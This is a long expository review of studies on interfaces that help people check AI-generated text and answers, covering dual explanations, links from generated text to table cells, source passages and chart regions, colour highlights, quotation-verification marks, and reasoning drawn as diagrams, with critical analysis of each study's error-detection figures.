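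Explanations can work much better when readers have the material for checking them in front of them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. When a language model's explanations were added, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, up from 27.5%, and agreed with 89.2% of its right ones, up from 62.5%. Explanations from experts helped less, raising these shares to 36.2% and 68.3%.

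A likely reason is that an LSAT question includes the text its answer depends on. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with that text, much as people could compare a highlighted path with the maze. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

### Why arguments for both sides can help

Palod and colleagues compare dual explanations, which argue both for and against an answer, to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding. A one-sided explanation gives the reader no opposing case to weigh. In one of their examples, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case for this answer went through the calculation. The case against it listed slips that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one part, which would change the result to π²/4 + 2. A reader who noticed that the case against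 identified no actual error had some reason to accept the answer.

Si and colleagues asked participants how they had decided between the two sides. In 41.8% of cases, people chose the more convincing argument. In another 26.9%, GPT-3.5 had failed to make a case for the wrong side, so both arguments led to the same answer and people chose it. A stronger model can probably argue well for either side, so such agreement may be much rarer now. Choosing the more convincing argument is risky for the same reason, since it relies on how persuasive the prose is.

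The case against an answer may also help by making people stop and think. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that reasons why an AI might be wrong could keep users from believing it without thinking it through. The experiment by Si and colleagues can't separate this effect from a simpler one. People who saw both sides did not see the model's own verdict, so some of the benefit may have come from having no verdict to follow.

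Dual explanations also make people doubt right answers. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, replacing a one-sided explanation with arguments for both sides raised participants' accuracy by 21 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the change helps overall only when the model is wrong more than 14/(14 + 21) = 40% of the time. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' participants gives about 36%. Few people would keep using a model that was wrong so often, so dual explanations make most sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. *Adjust for Trust* also proposes limiting the harm by showing the case against an answer only when the user's trust is high.

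Where a source exists, showing it may be simpler. People shown Wikipedia passages did about as well as people shown arguments for both sides when GPT-3.5 was wrong, and somewhat better when it was right, though neither difference was clear. Arguments for both sides are more useful for problems like those in the examination, where there is no passage to show.

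## Links from generated text to the data or passage behind it

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never clicked on a source. A reader who does open one still has to find the relevant line. A link from a number or phrase to the exact cell or sentence behind it removes most of that searching, so it should make checking quicker. But it helps people catch errors only if it leads to the right place and the error is visible there.

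### Three ways to make a link

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, describe a method called SymGen for text about a table or similar data. With the manager's table of shop sales, it would work like this:

1. The model receives the table with a name for every cell, such as `north.winter` and `north.spring`.
2. It writes the names where the figures should go: "Northern sales fell from `north.winter` to `north.spring`."
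3. A parser, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, replaces each name with the value in that cell. The manager reads "Northern sales fell from £2.0 million to £1.3 million."
4. When the manager points at "£1.3 million", a label describes the cell and the cell lights up in the table.

The model can also write a calculation for the program to carry out. In one example, the program added a basketball team's points from two quarters to get its half-time score, and the total was linked to both cells. In a variant of the method, the model writes ordinary prose first, then rewrites it with cell names.

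Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, link summaries to running text rather than tables, in their case doctors' notes about patients. They prompt GPT-4 to summarise a note, split the summary into short claims, and then find the passage in the note that matches each claim. The summary and the note appear side by side, with the claims in light blue. Pointing at either a claim or its matching passage highlights the other.

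According to one summary, the doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. The link led to a line describing her hypertension as stable, and the doctor's note asked for new values only for cholesterol. A reader who followed the link could see the contradiction. If GPT-4 finds no matching passage, the claim stays unhighlighted, which may also warn the reader.

In a third method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, the links lead back to the question. It suits problems that contain all the facts needed to solve them. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to repeat the question with a numbered tag around each key fact. The model then writes its reasoning and puts the same tag around each fact where it uses it. The prompt includes eight worked examples, and software turns the tags into colours. For example, a question might give northern sales of £2.0 million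 in winter and £1.3 million in spring and ask how much they fell. The two amounts might be yellow and blue in the question, and they would have the same colours in the line "£2.0 million − £1.3 million = £0.7 million".

Across five models from 2024, the tags also raised the models' own average accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on arithmetic, question answering and logic.

### Links that software guarantees and links that a model generates

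In SymGen, each linked number is copied from the cell it links to, so the two cannot differ. In Traceable Text and Highlighted Chain of Thought, the model generates both the words and the link, so it can link a phrase to an unrelated passage.

SymGen guarantees only that a value is copied correctly from the cell the model chooses, and the model can choose the wrong cell. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged that 99.77% pointed to the right cell when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries and 99.52% when GPT-4 did. A simple program that searched the table for matching values was right for only 35% and 46% of references, respectively. Such a search can't distinguish between cells that hold the same number, and the table for one game has hundreds of cells.

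Links to running text were less reliable. Medical experts reviewed 159 links that GPT-4 had made for ten notes and found 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 were slightly off in meaning. For instance, GPT-4 linked "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often but not always causes both. The remaining 12 were wrong, mostly because the summary itself contained an error. A typical summary had 150 words and a typical note 300, but the experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to check each summary and its links, which is longer than most organisations could spend on every summary.

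A sentence can also be false even if its link is correct. Suppose northern sales fell to £1.3 million in spring, but the model writes "Northern sales rose to `north.spring`". The manager reads "Northern sales rose to £1.3 million", points at the figure and finds £1.3 million in the right cell. The word "rose" is wrong but has no link, so the manager can discover the mistake only by looking at the winter figure as well.

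Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correct reference may be wrong. When they tested SymGen on financial questions, GPT-3.5 sometimes referred to all the right figures and then named the wrong company as the highest. They suspect the references made the comparison harder, because the model was writing the names of cells and the values it had to compare were not in its own text.

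The model may also pick the wrong cell. If it wrote `other.spring` by mistake, the manager would read "Northern sales fell to £3.1 million". The label would show that the figure belonged to the other regions, but a manager who compared only the numbers would find that they matched. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article about SymGen from the researchers' own university, warns that a person checking the text might not notice such a mistake.

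Links to passages can fail in a similar way, because a genuine passage may not show whether the claim is true. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a system that finds supporting passages for a model's answers. Eight people rated how useful the passages were. One passage from a police report named an officer under the heading "Use of force details" but did not make clear whether he had used force.

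### Faster checking and noticing errors

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to check summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with SymGen links and two without, and earned a reward for each correct judgement. Every summary had a 50% chance of containing an error.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per summary | 2.50 | 1.98 |
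| Confidence in the judgement (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

Links cut the checking time by about 21%, but people were equally likely to identify errors with and without them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since links make a text easier to check without changing whether it is correct. That explanation holds only if people check just as thoroughly when checking is laborious, which they did not do in the maze experiments. The basketball participants knew their whole task was to look for errors and were paid to find them, so a busy reader without links might give up much sooner than they did.

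The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 60 people, each condition had at most 120 judgements, and only about 60 of those were of a summary with an error. The study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the error detection rate.

Links should expose the errors in this study well. The researchers created each error by replacing a reference with another whose value was within 2 of the original. In a practice example, the summary gave the player Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. Pointing at the 38 showed that it was his team's percentage of successful three-point shots. None of the planted errors was a false word next to a correct number, like "rose" in the manager's sentence, so the study didn't test whether links help or harm in those cases.

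Traceable Text had a much larger effect on accuracy, in a task that involved more than finding errors. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked 21 people, 16 of them from a university-affiliated patient and family advisory council, to answer questions about medical notes. Their median age was 60, and one person did not finish. Each question came with a note and a summary, and participants had links for half the questions.

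Four questions were about summaries with real GPT-4 errors, and answering them correctly required noticing that the summary disagreed with the note. Four others were about summaries that participants knew experts had verified. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all the right options and no others, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

| | Without links | With links |
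|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% | 90% |
| Minutes per question, summaries with errors | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Minutes per question, all summaries | 2.5 | 1.4 |

For the summaries with errors, 5 of 40 answers were correct without links and 28 of 40 with them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The verified summaries are a better test of whether links help people understand a note, since there was no error to overcome. For those, links raised the number of correct answers from 30 of 40 to 36 of 40, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

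In the Traceable Text study, people without links misjudged most of the faulty summaries but were about as confident as people with links. In the SymGen study, people were more confident with links but caught no more errors. A researcher who collected only confidence ratings would have concluded that SymGen helped people judge correctly and that Traceable Text did not.

Nobody had to say whether a summary was wrong, so the 70% is not an error detection rate. It also depends on only four questions, which the researchers designed to be tricky, and less misleading questions would probably produce a smaller gap. Still, the task is closer to ordinary reading than the basketball task is. Patients usually open a summary to find out what the doctor advised, and a link may show them an error they were not looking for.

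At the end of the session, participants spent a few minutes reading their own medical notes with the links. Six started from the summary and used the links to look up details, and five started from the note and used the links to understand difficult passages. Only two followed links in both directions, mostly to check whether the summary was true. One participant found an error in the doctor's note itself.

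Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look well supported, and that easy access to single passages might discourage people from reading the whole note. They say these risks need close study before anyone deploys the design.

### Highlights that make wrong answers more believable

Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge whether models' answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct. Each student judged ten answers and had up to two minutes for each, without scratch paper or outside help. The researchers randomly assigned the students to see the answers with coloured highlights or the same answers without them. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

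| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Verification accuracy, half the answers wrong (calculated) | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.39 | 1.14 |

Students with highlights worked about a quarter faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Their over-reliance was 45%, compared with 28% for the other group. The calculated d′ suggests they were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

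The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, then based on the published spread of scores, the gap on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the gap on right answers is only 0.9 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers treated time-outs. They recorded each one as a verdict of "incorrect", reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer has little confidence in it. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out on a wrong answer counted as a caught error, though time-outs on right answers would have lowered their score.

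Some of the wrong answers that students accepted show how highlights can mislead. In one problem, a festival costs 420, a youth club will pay a fifth of that, and the organiser already has 90. The club's share is 84, so the organiser still needs 420 − 84 − 90 = 246. The model worked out the 84 but subtracted only the 90, and answered 330. It had highlighted the right facts, so a student who followed the colours would have found every number in the question, but no colour marked the subtraction it had left out.

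Another question was how many field goals an American football player had kicked in the last quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted two of them and answered "two". Here the colours drew attention away from the third field goal, which was evidence against the answer.

In the maze experiments, following the highlighted line exposed any error. With the colours in Highlighted Chain of Thought, it is easy to check whether the model copied facts correctly, but much harder to check how it used them or what it left out. Students may have checked only the copied facts and thought that was enough.

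Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right more often than the 50% in their experiment. They estimate that highlights would raise verification accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points on the datasets they considered.

If m is the share of answers that are right, highlights start to help where the two groups have the same verification accuracy:

84.48m + 54.83(1 − m) = 78.82m + 72.21(1 − m), so m = 17.38/23.04 ≈ 0.75.

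By this measure, highlights help when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right in 90 cases out of 100, verification accuracy is 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. Readers with highlights reject about 14 right answers instead of 19, but they accept 4.5 wrong ones instead of 2.8. Someone who accepted everything unread would score 90%, better than either group, but would catch no errors. For a reader checking because errors could do serious harm, the increase in accepted errors matters more than the improvement in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues warn about medicine, law and finance, and advise treating highlights as an aid to inspection, not as proof.

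### Marks that show whether a quotation is genuine

A designer can also ask the model to quote its source word for word and have ordinary software search the source for the quotation. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for people who write stories about climate change. The model answers questions using 162 research documents and includes quotations from them. The software compares each quotation with the document and underlines it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking on a quotation opens the document at that passage.

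This avoids relying on the model to judge its own quotations, but a green line means only that the document contains those words or nearly the same ones. The document may be wrong or out of date, and the model may draw a false conclusion from a genuine quotation.

The study involved 26 creative professionals, most with more than eight years' experience. Each spent 20 minutes developing story ideas with the coloured system and 20 minutes with a plain version. The plain version also showed quotations and had numbered badges that opened the source documents, but the quotations had no colours and did not respond to clicks.

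| Average per person | Plain version | Coloured version |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Times pointing at a citation | 3.46 | 21.35 |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| Ease of verification (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.38 |

The differences in trust and in pointing were statistically significant, but those in documents opened and in ease of verification were not. Xu and colleagues interpret the sixfold increase in pointing as greater engagement with verification. However, much of the increase reflects the larger number of things to point at. In the coloured version, 525 of the 555 instances of pointing were on the underlined quotations, which did not react to the pointer in the plain version. The other 30 were on the numbered badges, about 1.2 per person, compared with 3.46 in the plain version.

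There is better evidence that the colours guided attention. People who pointed at both doubtful and green underlines did so 3.24 times per doubtful quotation and 0.86 times per green one. The researchers also checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found problems with 79 of them. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. They did not check the green ones this way, so the number of bad quotations the software missed is unknown.

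Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants noticed these errors. They suggest that the marks may help people calibrate their trust, but the rise in trust is not evidence of this, because both versions used the same model with the same settings and their answers were presumably about equally reliable.

More detailed links can also lower trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a system that breaks a model's answers about research papers into separate claims and compares them with claims and evidence in the papers. The 26 researchers in the study trusted the model's text significantly less with this system than with ordinary citations. One possible reason for the contrast with the climate study is that about 94% of the quotations in that study were strong matches, so participants saw mostly reassuring green. Despite their lower trust, the researchers in *PaperTrail*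 edited the model's text in much the same way with either kind of link, because time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from making real use of the evidence.

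## Generated sentences and answers that point into a chart or page

SymGen links a number in a sentence to a table cell. Other systems link sentences to charts or pages, and highlight the bars, the stretch of line or the part of the page that a sentence describes when the reader points at it.

Without such a link, a reader may look at the wrong part of the chart. For a Stanford dissertation, *Understanding the Interactions Between Text and Visualizations*, Dae Hyun Kim (2021) asked people what they had learned from captioned line charts. When a caption described a minor feature, people were more likely to report the chart's most noticeable feature instead. For one set of charts, they rated their reliance on the chart at 4.7 out of 5 and on the caption at 2.6. A reader who sees a claim about a small dip may therefore never examine the dip if the chart also shows a steep rise.

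### From a sentence to the right bars

Kim also built software that links sentences in reports to the tables they describe. It predates today's chatbots and works on text that people wrote, but it shows the steps that any such link requires. Take the sentence "Sales in the north fell between winter and spring", about the manager's table of shop sales:

1. *Read the table.* The software works out which cells are headers and which hold data. Here the rows are regions and the columns are quarters.
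2. *Match the words.* "North" matches a row header, and "winter" and "spring" match two column headers. When a phrase shares no words with a header, the software compares their meanings numerically. In one report it matched "talking about topics" to "Discuss issues".
3. *Select the data.* The sentence has no figures to look up, so the software takes the cells where the matched row and columns cross: £2.0 million and £1.3 million.
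4. *Mark the evidence.* In Kim's document reader, clicking on the sentence turns those cells yellow. To mark a chart instead, the software also needs the chart's specification, which records what each bar's height, position and colour stand for. In a chart with one bar per region and quarter, it can then light up the two northern bars.

Matching words to headers works less well when the evidence lies in cells that the sentence doesn't name. To check "Sales fell more in the north than anywhere else", for example, the reader would need to see the other regions too, but "anywhere else" matches no header. Kim lists phrases such as "all but" among the problems left for later work.

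Kim tested the software on 330 pairs of sentences and tables. It found exactly the right cells for 48.8% of them. For another 30.5% it missed some cells but added no wrong ones, and for the remaining 20.7% it included at least one wrong cell.

### Finding the evidence for a sentence

Fourteen people then used the document reader to find the cells that a sentence referred to. Each person did this for 12 sentences with these imperfect links and 12 without links.

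| Highlighted cells | Right cells chosen | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 48.6 |
| All sentences with links | 73.1% | 37.5 |
| – exactly the right cells | 78.1% | 32.8 |
| – some right cells missing | 76.8% | 32.9 |
| – some wrong cells included | 53.6% | 60.8 |

Links made people faster and more accurate on average. People did almost as well with incomplete links as with perfect ones, but they took longer with links to the wrong cells than with no links. Kim concludes that designers should worry more about wrong links than missing ones. Even when the highlights were exactly right, people chose different cells about a fifth of the time, so they weren't simply copying the highlights.

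The 12 sentences with links were not the same as the 12 without, so some of the improvement may come from easier sentences. The result for wrong links is even less certain, because it is based on two sentences per person, and sentences that the software mismatched may also be harder for people.

Finding the evidence is only the first step in checking a claim, and nobody in this experiment had to say whether a sentence was true. Still, the links may encourage people to look at the evidence. One person who tried the reader said they would usually trust the text and not read the table carefully, but the links made them look back and forth between the two.

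### Explanations that describe the bars

Kim's second system answers questions about a chart. One chart showed how common chaplains thought extremism was in each religion, and someone asked, "Which religion has the longest orange component?" The software used the chart's specification to match orange to the response "common" and a bar's length to a percentage. It turned the question into a query, ran the query on the table and got the answer "Muslims". Then it translated the query back into words that describe the chart: "I looked up 'Religion' of the longest orange bar."

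Kim's explanations come directly from the query that produced the answer, unlike those a language model writes, so they can reveal when a right answer was a fluke. One question was how often Brazil and Russia had swapped places in a ranking by economic output. The system got the right number, but its explanation showed that it had counted the lines for the two countries instead of the swaps.

Sixteen people judged whether answers to 20 such questions were correct. Ten of the answers came from people, five with an explanation and five without. The other ten came from the system, five with explanations that mentioned only the data and five with explanations that described the bars or lines.

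| Answer and explanation | Judged correctly | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person's answer, no explanation | 87.5% | 26.2 |
| Person's answer and explanation | 91.3% | 26.0 |
| System's answer, explained by data | 95.0% | 23.7 |
| System's answer, explained by bars or lines | 98.8% | 26.7 |

People were right in 79 of 80 judgements with the explanations that described the chart and in 70 of 80 with no explanation. However, the answers came from different sources, and Kim warns that the system's mistakes may have been easier to spot than people's mistakes. The figures also measure only verification accuracy, not the error detection rate. None of the explanations significantly reduced the time people took, though nobody had asked them to work quickly.

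People rated the system as significantly more transparent when it described the bars or lines than when it gave no explanation. They also rated it as more transparent with these descriptions than with human-written explanations, perhaps because the system worded its explanations more consistently. Their trust differed little between these conditions, and no rating was significantly higher when the system described the chart than when it mentioned only the data.

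These explanations describe what to look for, but readers still have to find the longest orange bar themselves. Kim suggests that highlighting it might help.

### Summaries that light up a line chart

*ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to write summaries of line charts that show change over time, and ordinary software to calculate peaks and trends. A dashed line marks each sentence that refers to data, and pointing at the sentence highlights the matching part of the chart.

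Wang and colleagues say this helps readers notice errors, but whether it does probably depends on the kind of error. They examined 80 summaries from four models that are now old and found 199 errors in 1,083 sentences. The table below lists five of the ten kinds of error they identified. The last column is an inference from how highlighting works, since they did not test it.

| Error | Share of errors | Would highlighting expose it? |
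|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction, such as "rose" for a fall | 22.1% | Usually, since the highlighted line visibly falls |
| Important change left out | 22.1% | No, since there is no sentence to point at |
| Ordinary peak or trough described as the highest or lowest point | 12.6% | Only if the reader looks at the rest of the line |
| Two lines confused or wrongly compared | 10.0% | Only if both lines light up |
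| Size of a change misjudged, such as "sharp" for a mild fall | 9.1% | Only if the reader compares it with other changes |

Highlighting therefore seems to work best for claims that a reader can judge from the highlighted part alone. If the claim is that something is the highest or the sharpest, fading the rest of the chart could hide the evidence against it.

The system is partly designed to make fewer of these errors. On a set of 75 charts, its summaries had 0.14 errors per sentence, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4 alone. Six people also rated the summaries for accuracy, fluency and how well they matched the chart, and gave ChartInsighter an average of 3.79 out of 5 and GPT-4 alone 2.86.

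Those ratings concern the quality of the text. Wang and colleagues did not compare readers with and without the links, so they have no error detection rate. They illustrate the links with an imagined journalist who checks a summary of carbon dioxide emissions and notices that it calls a decline in Britain "sharp", although the declines in the United States were much sharper.

### A chat that points at the chart

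A separate team tested a linked chart with users. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIZTA*, built a chat assistant for statistical charts that many people find hard to read, such as box plots. VizTA, as the system is called, makes its links in four steps:

1. The software gives every part of the chart an identifier, such as a code for one box or one outlying dot.
2. It passes the identifiers and the data behind them to the model GPT-4o.
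3. When the model writes about a part of the chart, it adds that part's identifier to the sentence.
4. The software turns the identifier into a small numbered label. When the reader points at the label, that part of the chart lights up and its value appears.

Unlike in SymGen, the model writes the numbers itself and may get them wrong. The reader can compare the sentence with the value that appears on the chart.

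A reader can also link in the other direction, by dragging part of the chart into a question and asking what "this" means without having to describe it.

The researchers divided 24 people into two groups of 12 with similar chart-reading skills. One group used VizTA and the other used a chat assistant without the links. Everyone answered 16 multiple-choice questions about four charts, then gave spoken answers to four open questions about two more charts.

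| | Without links | VizTA |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Spoken answers without a misunderstanding | 75.0% | 97.9% |
| Exact values cited in spoken answers, whole group | 31 | 117 |
| Messages to the assistant per multiple-choice chart | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but they don't show that the links caused the improvement. The researchers also gave the assistant without links less information about the chart, leaving out its data and the notes on what each part meant. One participant in that group complained that the assistant couldn't give precise values. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the same information and remove only the links from one.

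The questions also tested whether people understood the chart, not whether they noticed the assistant's mistakes. The assistant rarely misreported values, but it could make mistakes when reasoning from them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adequately measure how much people relied on the assistant, though they noticed that some people with weaker chart-reading skills relied on it heavily.

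In interviews, one participant who had no links said they did not know how to verify their understanding, while a VizTA user said they could do this easily. These comments show whether people felt able to check, but not whether they caught more errors.

### Words that a program works out from the data

VizTA, ChartInsighter and SymGen all rely on a language model to write words such as "rose" and "higher". *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Bond, Piscitelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compute such words from the data.

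Their tool helps an author link an article's claims to data so that readers can trace them. One AI agent looks for phrases that could be computed from the data, such as "better than", "largest" or "growing". For each phrase the author selects, a second agent writes a short piece of code that should produce exactly that phrase. For "Northern sales fell", the code might compare the northern figures for winter and spring and return "fell" if spring is lower or "rose" if it is higher. The tool runs the code, and if the result doesn't match the phrase, it sends the second agent a description of the error so the agent can try again.

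The finished article runs on a programming language called Fluid, which tracks the data each result depends on. When the reader points at "fell", the article highlights the figures that the code used. If someone corrects the table to show that northern sales rose, the word changes too.

This can expose an author's mistake before publication. If the author writes "rose" but the code keeps returning "fell", the author can correct the sentence.

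But the code can produce the right word for the wrong reason. Total sales in the manager's table fell too, so code that compared the totals would also return "fell" and pass the automatic test. Bond and colleagues therefore ask the author to point at the new link and approve or reject it. In this case, the author would see the totals highlighted instead of the northern figures.

They also tested for this problem by changing the data and checking whether the code still gave the right words. They used descriptions of tables from scientific articles and report that GPT-4o often wrote suitable code even for fairly complex phrases. They evaluated the code that models write, but did not measure how often readers detected errors or collect readers' ratings. It is therefore unknown whether readers would use the links to question a claim.

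### Numbers that a model reads from a picture

All these methods except CoExVQA, described below, need the data behind the chart. Often only a picture of the chart survives, so anyone who wants the numbers has to measure them from it. Language models that accept images can now attempt this, but He, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* that these models often get the values wrong when the chart has no printed numbers, even though they usually get the rows and columns right.

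Wrong values in a table extracted from a chart are harder to notice than missing rows because they look like correct ones. He et al. interviewed five people who had often extracted data from charts, all of whom mainly used tools in which they mark each point by hand. One trusted this slow method because "I can see exactly where each annotated point is in the chart". A table from a language model doesn't show which part of the chart each value came from, so people cannot easily check it.

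He and colleagues trained a model to read positions on a chart's axes before it learned to extract whole tables. They combined it with an interface for checking and correcting the values, and concluded from a user study that the combination reduces manual work without making the data less reliable. Based on the interviews, someone checking an answer needs to see where each value is on the original chart, not on a new chart drawn from the extracted values.

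### Boxes around the answer on a page

CoExVQA, a system for answering questions about images of document pages, comes closest to a direct test of whether pointing exposes errors. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*. The system first makes a heat map of the parts of the page that seem relevant to the question. It then draws a box where it predicts the answer will be, and produces the answer from the contents of that box alone.

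The box shows readers the only part of the page that the model could use when it wrote the answer, but not why the model chose that spot.

This restriction seems to make the model less accurate. On one large set of documents, CoExVQA answered 61% of questions exactly right, while the unrestricted model it builds on answered 80% exactly right. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the unrestricted model received a more detailed image of the page.

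The errors are often easy to see. In a test on a different set of documents, the box covered an average of 70% of the area containing the true answer when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. In one case, the model gave a total bill of $1,000.00 instead of 262.05, and its box contained no readable text.

Other errors require a closer look. When asked about spending on publications in 1987, the model put the box in the right place but misread 10,596 as 10,646. To catch this error, a reader would have to compare the digits, not just check the position of the box.

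Seventeen volunteers evaluated 204 examples in total. In one task, they judged whether the explanation supported the model's answer. In another, they saw only the heat map and box and tried to answer the question themselves.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants correctly identified whether the model was right | 88% | 91% |
| Participants found the right answer from the explanation alone | 88% | 15% |

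The 91% is an error detection rate. The two figures in the first row give a d′ of about 2.5, higher than the values of about 2 calculated for people who checked answers against news articles. But the tasks were very different, and many of the questions about pages asked only for a name, a date or an amount.

More importantly, Indrehus and colleagues report no comparison with people who had the page and the answer but no box. Those people might have caught nearly as many errors by reading the page. The study therefore shows that people can check these answers well, but not how much the box helps them catch errors or whether it saves time, which might be its main benefit on a crowded page.

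The second row shows that when the model was wrong, people could seldom find the right answer from the heat map and box. Even if these exposed the error, people would have had to search the rest of the page to correct it.

On a scale of 1 to 7, participants also agreed that the box helped them verify answers (6) and that they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong (5.76). Indrehus and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations do not encourage blind trust, though the detection rate is better evidence of that.

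A single box works best when the answer appears in one place on the page. For the manager's claim that sales fell by 12%, a box could only surround the winter and spring totals, and the manager would still have to calculate the percentage.

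## Reasoning steps drawn as a diagram

A percentage takes only a step or two to calculate, but many answers depend on a longer series of steps that build on each other. Models usually write this reasoning as paragraphs, so a reader who doubts a number has to search the text to find where it came from. In a diagram, lines can connect each result to the numbers used to produce it.

### One problem in four formats

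Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of showing a model's solutions to school maths problems. Take an invented problem, simpler than most of theirs. A shop receives 4 boxes of 12 mugs, finds 6 mugs broken and sells the rest for £5 each. How much money does it take? The answer is £210, but suppose the explanation adds the broken mugs instead of subtracting them. The four formats would look like this:

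- *Plain text* gives all the steps at once: "4 boxes of 12 make 48 mugs. That leaves 48 + 6 = 54 mugs to sell. 54 × £5 = £270."
- *Stepped text* splits the same explanation into blocks, which appear one at a time when the reader presses a button.
- *Pseudo-code* sets the steps out like a computer program, with lines such as `unbroken = mugs + broken`. A panel shows the value of each quantity as the reader runs through the lines.
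- The *node-link graph* has a box for each quantity and lines for the operations. "Mugs: 48" and "broken: 6" lead to "unbroken: 54", which joins "price: £5" and leads to "takings: £270". A short text appears below the graph.

Zhou and colleagues wanted the formats to differ only in presentation, so they didn't ask a model to write four separate explanations. They produced them in three steps:

1. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet put tags around the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in each solution. Another tag recorded which step contained a planted error.
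2. The researchers made a template for each format that fixed its layout and controls.
3. A language model combined the tagged solution with each template to make a web page.

The tags and templates keep the content similar, but they can't guarantee that it is identical, because a model also wrote the final pages.

The researchers made 50 correct explanations and 450 with planted errors, each four to seven steps long. The nine kinds of error included wrong calculations, missing steps, unit conversion mistakes and numbers that didn't match the question.

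### What the students caught

The results come from 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each saw one randomly assigned format and judged ten explanations, with no time limit. When they thought an explanation was wrong, they also had to say which step contained the error.

| | Plain text | Stepped text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification accuracy | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
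| Faulty step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per explanation | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate, and significantly better at locating the faulty step, with all three new formats than with plain text. They were also a little faster, but the differences in time between formats were not significant.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten explanations were wrong. Someone who rejected all ten without reading them would score 90%, which is better than the average for any format. Someone who rejected 79% of explanations at random would score about 73.5% on average, like the students with plain text, and someone who rejected 94.5% at random would score about 85.6%, like the students with the graph. In principle, the whole improvement could have come from students rejecting more explanations, even if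 the graph didn't help them tell right ones from wrong ones.

The abstract calls the 85.6% an error detection rate, but it also includes the judgements of right explanations. If d is the error detection rate and a is the share of right explanations that students accepted, then

accuracy = 0.9d + 0.1a.

Since a must lie between 0 and 1, the detection rate was between 71% and 82% with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph. Students with the graph therefore caught more errors, however they judged the right explanations. But they may also have rejected more of the right explanations.

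The study can't settle this, because each student saw only one correct explanation, which gives about 31 judgments per format. If students wrongly rejected 20% of the correct explanations, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points for one format and 10 for the difference between two. A format could make students much more likely to reject correct explanations without the study detecting it.

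Locating the faulty step is stronger evidence, because students can't do it just by being suspicious. A random guess would pick the faulty step 14% to 25% of the time, depending on the number of steps. The paper doesn't make clear whether its percentages for locating the step refer to all wrong explanations or only to those that students rejected. Either way, a calculation from the averages puts the graph at least 10 points ahead of plain text. So the graph, or something that came with it, probably helped students find errors, although this measure doesn't account for false alarms either.

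Zhou and colleagues chose to show each student nine wrong explanations and one right one so that each student would see every kind of error once. A balanced version would have needed 18 explanations, which they feared would tire people. But they could have shown each student five of each and spread the nine kinds of error across students, which would have given five times as many judgements of right explanations in a session of the same length.

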